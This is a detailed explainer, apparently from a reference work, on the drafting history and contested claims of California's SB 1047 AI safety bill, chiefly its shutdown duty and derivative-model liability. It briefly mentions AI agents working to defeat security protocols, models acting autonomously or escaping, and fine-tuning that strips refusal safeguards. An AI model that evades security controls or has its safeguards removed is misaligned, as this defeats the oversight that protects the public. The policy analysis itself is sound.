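# Contested technical claims in the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047

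## What was SB 1047, and what did it ask of developers?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. On the day he introduced it, his office promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" for developers of the largest systems in a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The release also announced CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. Wiener and the committees then rewrote much of the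 safety part. The heading of the final print, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists ten sets of amendments, five in each house. A reader checking someone's claim about the bill therefore needs to know which version that person had read.

### Weights, fine-tuning and compute

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit the training data. After training, they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

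Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run, copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Participants in the 2024 debate usually called these open-weight models "open source". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for a June hearing, described a trade-off: open models are easier for outside experts to examine than closed ones, but also easier to misuse, because people with bad intentions can change them.

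The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can be very cheap because it starts from finished weights. The committee's staff offered a rough comparison. OpenAI had told customers that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A leaked specification, which the staff warned might not be reliable, put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. People can also alter a finished model without changing its weights, for instance by connecting it to tools or other software.

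Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. According to the committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of that. The smallest computing cluster the bill regulated could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, so at full speed it would reach 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they never reach the theoretical maximum speed.

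### From outline to veto

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, which stated an intention to legislate. He introduced SB 1047 itself on February 7, 2024. The Senate amended it five times in the spring and passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1 (Tech Policy Press, 2024).

The Assembly changed more of the bill. Amendments on June 5 added a cost test, so a model had to be expensive as well as large to be covered. On June 18 the Assembly's privacy committee considered a long list of further changes, which Wiener accepted, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. The June 20 version of the bill included them. Among other changes, it replaced the original term "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and removed an exemption that had been in the text since February. Another amended version followed on July 3.

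The last large revision came on August 15, when Wiener announced amendments he had worked out after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. The sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists limits on civil penalties first. Some of the changes came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported the main ones. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the threat of perjury, and people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model no longer risked counting as its developer. The amendments also dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The changes were published on August 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and a final set followed on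 August 22.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, although the status line in LegiScan's *Comments* (2024) lists the vote as 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost.

### What the enrolled version required

The enrolled version of SB 1047 is the text that went to the governor. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has a copy, titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

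SB 1047's duties fell on developers of covered models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers were to calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. The bill called copies below that threshold, whether altered or not, covered model derivatives. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the two compute figures every year, but it could not change the dollar figures, which would only be adjusted for inflation.

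The duties were aimed at preventing a critical harm, which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
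- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm counted under the bill only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a model, the developer had to put protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, taking into account attackers as capable as a well-funded state group. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. If it used that ability, it had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

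The central document was the safety and security protocol, which set out the developer's protections and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to address the risks of someone modifying the model or using it to build another dangerous one. The protocol also had to state the conditions for a full shutdown and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General, and could redact it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws kept confidential. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted text. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures.

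Before releasing a trained model, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep records of the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and, as far as reasonably possible, to make sure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

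These rules also applied to a company's internal use of its own model. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the ban in the July text covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use, which left it unclear whether the ban applied to in-house use. The enrolled version resolved this by covering every use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law.

The bill would have required the developer to submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General within 30 days of first using or releasing the model in a way the rules covered.

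Every year that the model stayed in use, the developer had to review its protocol and safeguards and file a new statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fail, and describe how the signatory had checked that the company was complying. From January 1, 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish the audit report, redacted on the same terms as the protocol.

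The bill gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, starting when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe one had happened. An event qualified if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm and was one of four kinds: a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use to cause critical harm.

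The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also have sought court orders and damages. No new agency would have policed developers day to day. The Government Operations Agency would have written the audit rules, guidance and new compute thresholds, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members and the legislature's leaders the other four.

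Other parts of the bill drew less argument. It protected employees who took safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. CalCompute remained in the bill as a planning exercise that would start only if a later budget funded it.

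### The limited duty exemption

Until June 2024 the bill also offered developers an exemption from most of the duties. The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), called this exemption a "positive safety determination". Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to make any of the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes others might later make to the model.

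Before training, the developer had no model to test, so it had to argue by comparison. It could claim the exemption if it expected the new model to score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than either a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had the exemption. The developer then certified its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not claim the exemption could still train the model if it first met the full list of duties and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it could test the finished model and try again to claim the exemption.

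Wiener changed this mechanism several times. The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) protected a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties. The April 16 version introduced the name "limited duty exemption" and made the determination optional by changing "shall" to "may". The June 5 version lowered the standard from ruling out a hazardous capability to giving "reasonable assurance" that the model had none.

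The exemption was gone two weeks later. The Assembly committee's staff found it confusing that developers were expected to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22. Their second objection came from the opposite political direction. The bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so the staff saw little sense in exempting some of them entirely. From the June 20 print onward, the bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks.

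### The main versions compared

The table compares the main versions of the bill. The June 20 row uses the wording the committee attached to its analysis two days earlier. The Attorney General could sue under every version, so the last column lists only the body that would have overseen developers or written the rules.

| Text | Coverage test | Standard of care | Perjury clause | What a full shutdown had to stop | Regulator |
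| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Legislature, introduced February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance on benchmarks, or similar general capability | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, for the exemption; "reasonable assurance", for the protocol | Yes, for the certificate claiming the exemption | The model and all copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
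| California Legislature, April 16 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024 | As in February | Yes, now also for the yearly certificate of compliance | As in February | As in February |
| California Legislature, June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million; performance test dropped | "Reasonable assurance" for both, defined as less than full or practical certainty | Yes, for both certificates | Copies and derivatives held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models under standard, non-negotiated licenses | As in February |
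| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for June 20 | As on June 5, plus any covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, for certificates of compliance | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Frontier Model Division, moved to the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board |
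| California Legislature, enrolled September 3 | As on June 20, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None; a signed statement instead | Training, plus the covered model and derivatives where the developer controls them | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models; no Division |

SB 1047 used "reasonable assurance" as the standard for the safety protocol from the first day, before the June debate. The June 5 text extended the standard to the exemption and added a definition. The February text put claims of exemption under penalty of perjury, and by April 16 the bill did the same for the yearly certificate.

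### Who stood where

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill. By the June hearing, the committee's list of registered supporters also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the AI safety group Redwood Research and a few small investment firms, such as Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offered its support if Wiener amended the bill. The opponents on the list were mostly trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Researchers were split. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley also supported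 it, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, both of Stanford, opposed it. Among the companies building large models, OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic pressed for changes and got several of them. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Although Democrats in Sacramento had written the bill, at least nine Democratic members of Congress opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna.

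## Would the shutdown requirement have banned open-weight models?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its shutdown rule would have made it illegal to publish the weights of the largest models. The argument goes like this:

1. The developer of a covered model must be able to shut the model down.
2. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies or switch them off.
3. Therefore a developer that publishes the weights of a covered model breaks the law.

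Both sides accepted that a developer cannot recall published weights. A shutdown duty that covered copies on other people's machines would therefore have banned open-weight models. The answer depends on how the bill defined "full shutdown", and Wiener changed that definition at least three times.

Even if correct, the claim applied only to future models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that none of the models then available to the public had been trained with 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore not have forced anyone to withdraw an open-weight model already in use.

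### Who made the claim

According to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers by mid-June. The staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and would find it harder to release them openly.

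Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, wrote in an opposition letter the same month that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener quoted that phrase in his reply of July 1, but near the top he put the claim more strongly, writing that the bill "will effectively ban open source releases" was what critics claimed. He was also answering podcasts and social media posts, so he may have had blunter statements in mind. Y Combinator's claim about safety evaluations raises the separate question of who is responsible for harm done with released weights.

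Three more critics wrote about the kill switch provision in August, when the July 3 version of the bill was current. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, included a section on it in a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2. Fei-Fei Li wrote in an op-ed that the provision would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after releasing it. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected to it in a letter to Wiener on August 7.

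### How the definition changed

The California Legislature's February and April 16 texts both defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Neither version specified whose devices it meant, but the bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, this required the developer to be able to stop every copy in private hands anywhere, which nobody can do with published weights. A sympathetic reader could instead take "a person" to mean the developer, since the developer had the duty.

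Even read literally, these early versions would have banned the release only of covered models that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption. The shutdown duty ended once a model qualified, and the developer could then release the weights. The exemption was hard to get for an open-weight model, because the developer had to account for changes other people might make to it.

By June 5 Wiener had narrowed the definition to devices held by "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". The first was the company that had trained the original model. The second could have covered a published model running in a large commercial data center, but the new text excluded models obtained under a license that the owner neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. A standard open license fits that description because its terms are the same for everyone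 who downloads the model. The Chamber of Commerce called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", which was fair, because a reader has to work through two negatives to find out that it protects open-weight models.

The committee's staff then replaced the whole definition. They wanted developers to be able to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and they wanted to leave out derivatives beyond the developer's control. In the June 20 version, a full shutdown meant stopping any of the following:

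- the training of a covered model;
- "a covered model";
- "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

The words about control applied only to the last item, so a change meant to reassure open-source developers gave opponents a new argument, which they could still make about the July 3 version.

The August amendments added the missing words, so the second item in the California Legislature's enrolled version reads "a covered model controlled by a developer". They also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following". Read literally, the June wording might have been too lax, letting a developer comply by being able to stop only training.

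The enrolled version did not define control. A developer clearly does not control other people's copies of weights that anyone can download, but some cases would have remained uncertain. For example, if a company licensed its weights to a business partner and kept a contractual right to withdraw them, a court would have had to decide whether the company still controlled the partner's copy.

### Was a downloaded copy "a covered model"?

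The argument against Wiener that stays closest to the bill's text is in section F of the August 2 letter. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", because only the item about derivatives mentioned control. This reading is reasonable, because when drafters limit one item in a list but not the one next to it, a reader may assume they did so on purpose.

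The bill's definition of a derivative is a problem for this argument. From June 20, the first item in that definition was an unmodified copy of a covered model, which is what a person gets by downloading published weights. The downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the developer had to be able to shut it down only if it controlled that copy. On this reading, "a covered model" in the shutdown list meant the original on the developer's own machines.

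Earlier in the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz quoted the second item of this definition, on copies modified without fine-tuning, to argue that the bill applied to anyone who altered a model. Section F does not deal with the first item.

The definition does not quite settle the question, because a copy of the weights on someone else's computer is as much the model as the copy on the developer's server. If "a covered model" meant the model wherever it ran, the shutdown requirement applied to a downloaded copy under one item of the definition but not under the next.

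There are good reasons to prefer Wiener's reading, though. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a law some effect, and the broader reading would make the control limit pointless for unmodified copies. The bill's rules on cybersecurity and incident reports also paired the covered model with derivatives "controlled by the developer", which makes most sense if the covered model was the developer's own original.

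A court that still found the wording ambiguous could have looked at the bill's history, as Andreessen Horowitz noted in its section on vagueness. That history favored Wiener, because the committee's staff had written in June that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control" and that the open-source community could "rest easy".

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the think tank Brookings, accused the bill's opponents of misrepresenting it in several ways but called Li's version of this claim "more ambiguous". Li had written after the June 20 amendment, which limited the shutdown requirement for derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those a developer controlled. However, the amendment also applied the requirement to "a covered model" without that limit, which could seem to include a model whose weights were public. Brookings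 concluded that the tension between the two provisions could have caused confusion.

That is a fair judgment of the wording. Li had some basis in the text for her claim, but she was wrong to present the ban as a plain consequence of the bill, since the better reading was that it did not ban open-weight models. The Brookings article is less accurate about earlier versions of the bill, which it says "unambiguously" required developer control. That is roughly true of the June 5 version, but not of the February and April versions, which referred to "a person".

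Wiener also claimed too much. He wrote on July 1 that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. The February and April wording gives that claim little support, though he may well have intended the bill to work that way. He added that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession, but that amendment had created the ambiguity about "a covered model".

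Wiener repeated the point to Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that she had described the provision inaccurately and that the bill clearly did not require developers to be able to shut down a model after they had open-sourced it. Four days later he announced the amendments that limited the shutdown requirement to covered models a developer controlled. Wiener was probably right about what the bill meant in August, but he was probably wrong that the wording was clear, and the provision did need the change.

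### Did every model need a switch before training?

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the shutdown requirement would affect models the bill did not cover. The bill would have required developers to have the shutdown capability before they started training a model. The firm argued that it was impractical to know at that stage whether the model would be covered, and that every model would therefore, in effect, need a kill switch.

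This objection would have been much stronger in the spring. Under the February and April versions, a model could be covered because it performed about as well on benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. A developer cannot measure a model's performance until the model exists. The June 5 version dropped the performance test, which left only training compute and its cost as criteria.

Developers can estimate a training run's operations and cost in advance. They choose the size of the model and the amount of training data, which together largely determine the number of operations, and they have to arrange the hardware. A developer planning a run just below the threshold might be unsure whether it would stay there, because it could later decide to train for longer, but it could prepare as if the model were covered. A start-up planning a run of 10^24 operations would have to use a hundred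 times as many as planned to reach the threshold. By August, the claim that all models would need a shutdown switch was wrong.

### Would the switch have been a back door?

In the same section, Andreessen Horowitz compared kill switches to back doors in encryption. The firm described them as code that "bad actors" could exploit as easily as regulators could, and warned that developers would have to choose between making their models vulnerable and paying large penalties.

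The comparison depends on the switch being part of the model. No version of the bill required that, and the committee's staff rewrote the definition in June partly so that developers could put the capability in the hardware instead. Shutting down a model on a company's own servers can be as simple as stopping the program or turning off the machines, which any company that runs an online service can already do.

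The developer, not regulators, would have operated the shutdown switch, and the Attorney General would have had to go to court to force its use.

A smaller version of the worry is reasonable. A control that can quickly stop a whole service is a tempting target, and an intruder who took it over could cause an outage, which could be serious if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. This harm is different from that of a back door in encryption, which lets an attacker read other people's secrets.

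### Could customers have lost access?

Businesses that used a covered model through its developer had more reason to worry. Andreessen Horowitz warned that they might "suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General ordered a shutdown. The Attorney General would have had to ask a court for that order, and the committee's staff noted in June that this remedy was available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But if a court had granted the order, these customers would have lost the service.

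The July 3 version, as the firm quoted it, listed a full shutdown and deletion of the model among the possible remedies. AGORA's copy of the enrolled version listed neither, but still allowed injunctions and any other relief the court considered appropriate. The amendments therefore made the threat of shutdown or deletion less explicit but did not remove it.

A developer could also have shut a model down on its own initiative. Customers would have had some warning, because the developer's published protocol would have stated the conditions for a shutdown.

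The risk of losing access to a model in a shutdown mainly affected customers of closed models. A business running its own copy of an open-weight model does not depend on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. If customers had worried enough about shutdowns to change suppliers, some might have moved to open-weight models.

### The separate duty on computing clusters

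Operators of large computing clusters had a separate shutdown duty, which applied when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. Before the June rewrite, the operator had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The committee's version dropped the reference to an emergency and required the operator to be able to turn off the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. The enrolled version kept that duty and referred to "models under the customer's control".

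This rule could have affected a model after its developer published the weights. If a company had downloaded the weights and run them on a very large rented cluster, the original developer would not have needed to be able to stop that copy. The cluster operator would have needed that ability if the customer was using enough compute, regardless of who trained the model or whether it was a covered model.

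The rule was still far from a ban on publishing weights. It only required the operator to be able to shut the machines down, which a company that owns them can normally do anyway, and it did not say when the operator had to do so. It did not cover people running a model on their own computers or renting only a few machines.

The penalties for operators were also much smaller than those for developers. According to AGORA's copy of the enrolled text, an operator risked up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

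### The verdict for each version

The table covers only the developer's own shutdown duty, not the separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Version | Would the shutdown duty have stopped a developer from publishing a covered model's weights? |
| --- | --- |
| February 7 and April 16 | Yes, on a literal reading, unless the model qualified for the limited duty exemption. The text did not limit the duty to the developer's own devices. |
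| June 5 | No, if the developer used a standard open license. The exclusion was hard to follow, but it covered this case. |
| June 20 and July 3 | Probably not. Downloaded copies counted as derivatives, which the developer had to be able to stop only if it controlled them. The unqualified words "a covered model" left room for the opposite reading. |
| Enrolled version | No. The duty covered only models and derivatives that a developer controlled. |

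Y Combinator's use of "could" was defensible as a warning about unclear drafting, at least under the June 20 text. Andreessen Horowitz and Li went further and presented the less likely reading as what the bill required. After the Legislature published the amendments on August 19, the claim no longer had any basis in the text.

### What SB 53 did about shutdown

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, describes an amendment to Wiener's successor bill. The amendment would make large developers disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident, but would not require them to have that ability. The staff explicitly excluded open-weight models from the disclosure rule, whereas under SB 1047 readers had to infer the exclusion from the definition of a copy. The staff's reason was that developers of open-weight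 models do not control them and cannot fully shut them down "under any circumstance".

The bill described in the same committee analysis also addressed the complaint that people couldn't know in advance whether the rules would apply to them. The Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer, but had to consider how well people could tell this before training.

Newsom signed SB 53 later in 2025. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the law requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Moses lists emergency shutdown authority among the priorities for further legislation.

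On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the kill switch from the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security protocols. Five days after the order, Newsom's office named experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations on kill switches were due on November 16, and Moses, writing that day, was still waiting for the state to publish them.

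## Who would have answered for a modified copy of an open-weight model?

A developer allowed to publish a covered model's weights might still have withheld them if the law made it responsible for whatever strangers did with them. This objection did not depend on the shutdown clause, and it outlasted the August amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce raised it in April, when the March 20 version was current, arguing in *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee* (2024) that liability should rest with the user who intended harm because a developer could not foresee every use of its model. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* similarly predicted that a duty to prevent downstream modifications would make large open models hard to develop or use in California.

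### Retraining without limit

The spring versions of the bill divided models into originals and derivatives. The April 8 text defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model.

Unless the original qualified for the exemption, its developer would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to prevent people from causing a critical harm with a derivative, or from using the model to create a derivative that caused one. The developer would also have had to set "reasonable requirements" for people who made derivatives, and could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

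People who made derivatives had no duties under the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported SB 1047, confirmed this reading in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* and explained the problem with it. Suppose Meta published a large model and another company trained it for a further 10^27 operations, ten times the bill's main threshold. The result would still have been a derivative because the second company had not started from scratch. That company would have had no duties whether or not Meta's model was covered. If the model was covered, Meta would have answered for abilities that the other company had added.

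Quintin Pope and Jon Askonas had pointed out that someone could do this to any open model, however harmless. Another critic suggested that a developer might be unable to publish even untrained weights, which are random numbers. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which also supported the bill, agreed that it lacked a reasonable definition of a derivative.

Mowshowitz proposed a numerical limit on retraining. One critic who had raised the problem replied that the drafters could not anticipate every such case. He preferred a general duty on developers to make sure that training or releasing their models did not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. Wiener adopted a numerical limit in June and moved partway toward the general duty in August.

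### From a percentage to a dollar floor

Under the June 5 version, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this essentially the fix he had proposed. He reasoned that below the limit, the first developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. Fine-tuners couldn't apply the limit without knowing how much compute the original had used, so the June 5 version also required developers to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded it.

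The same version narrowed the rules on reporting safety incidents. The Chamber had said the earlier rules would deter open-source development. Mowshowitz read the change to mean that a developer no longer had to report what happened to copies outside its control.

In the June 20 version, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the limit of 25 percent of the original training compute with a fixed number. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. For a model just over the 10^26 threshold, the change made little difference, because 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. For larger models, the original developer's responsibility would have ended sooner. If the model had been trained with 10^27 operations, it would have ended at fine-tuning worth 3 percent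 of the original compute instead of 25 percent.

The staff also closed a loophole in the June 5 text, which exempted derivatives from most duties without saying that they had to belong to someone else. A company could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee's version made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, but several of the rewritten duties did not specify whose derivatives they applied to.

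The staff had doubts about the new limit, which left the first developer responsible for a model's safety even after fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much compute as the original training. They wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible", and they knew that far less fine-tuning could change how a model behaved. They responded by letting the planned Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

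In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng warned that the Division could use that power to change the fine-tuning threshold "arbitrarily" and bring small teams under the rules. "Arbitrarily" was too strong, since under the June 20 text the Division was to follow the scientific literature and recognized standards, and to aim at the riskiest models. But the text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the Division could have lowered the threshold a long way.

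In August Wiener added a minimum of $10 million in fine-tuning, which no agency could change, before someone who modified a model counted as a developer. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that, under a related change, a person had to do the full $10 million of fine-tuning themselves. This mattered for open models, which several people may have fine-tuned before a new user downloads them. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to cover groups that split up a fine-tuning run to stay under the minimum.

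### Three fine-tuned copies under the enrolled version

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model, and three other people fine-tune copies of it, spending $2,000, $15 million and $50 million on compute. The bill set limits in both dollars and operations, so the example also needs a price for compute. At the rate implied by the bill's two main thresholds, $100 million for 10^26 operations, the three amounts buy 2 × 10^21, 1.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations.

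The $50 million copy exceeds both limits, so it is a new covered model, and the person who fine-tuned it takes on a developer's duties. The $15 million copy exceeds the dollar limit but is below the compute limit, so it is a derivative of the original.

The $2,000 copy is much harder to classify. Under clause (f)(3) of the California Legislature's enrolled version, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning does not exceed 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the clause excludes every cheap fine-tune, including the $2,000 copy, which is also too small to be a new covered model.

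People who explained the bill read it differently. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stated outright that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. It added that someone who fine-tuned for less than $10 million had no obligations, which left the original developer as the only party that could have any.

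Lawyers disagreed about what counted as a derivative. The law firm Pillsbury counted any fine-tuned covered model and mentioned no minimum cost. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, included the $10 million minimum but also said that a derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is the test for a new covered model. Nobody seems to have pointed out that these explanations did not match the clause.

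| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations at the assumed price | Clause (f)(3) read literally | As Mowshowitz and the sponsors understood the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 2 × 10^21 | Neither a covered model nor a derivative | A derivative, for which the first developer is responsible |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | A derivative, for which the first developer is responsible | The same |
| $50 million | 5 × 10^25 | A new covered model, for which the fine-tuner is responsible | The same |

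A reader who stopped at the opening summary of Mowshowitz's guide could have been wrong about who was responsible for even the $15 million copy. The summary gave only the dollar test, which would have made the fine-tuner responsible. Mowshowitz added the compute test further down.

The gap was probably a drafting accident. The June 20 clause on derivatives had only a compute limit. By the enrolled version, the same phrase about cost appeared in the definitions of both a new covered model and a derivative. It protected small fine-tuners in the first definition, as Wiener intended, but in the second it excluded cheaply modified copies that the clause should have covered.

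A court would have had good reason to correct this. On the literal reading, removing a model's safeguards with $2,000 of fine-tuning would not have created a derivative, but removing them by another method would have, however little it cost, because clause (f)(2) has no minimum. The original developer would also have answered for a stranger's $15 million project but not for the cheap changes it could most easily predict.

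Even under the literal reading, the first developer would have kept some responsibility. It would still have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A court could also have found that the original model had "materially enabled" whatever the $2,000 copy did.

Falling computing prices would have opened a second gap. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. A fine-tuning run could then have exceeded the compute limit without reaching the dollar limit, and the fine-tuned model would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Deleting the stray phrase about cost would not have closed this gap, but the Government Operations Agency could have closed it by raising the compute limit.

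### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The enrolled version required the developer to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what a developer can foresee. Language models usually refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to. The effects of that training are in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove those effects with further training. By 2024, researchers had found that a small amount of fine-tuning could do this cheaply.

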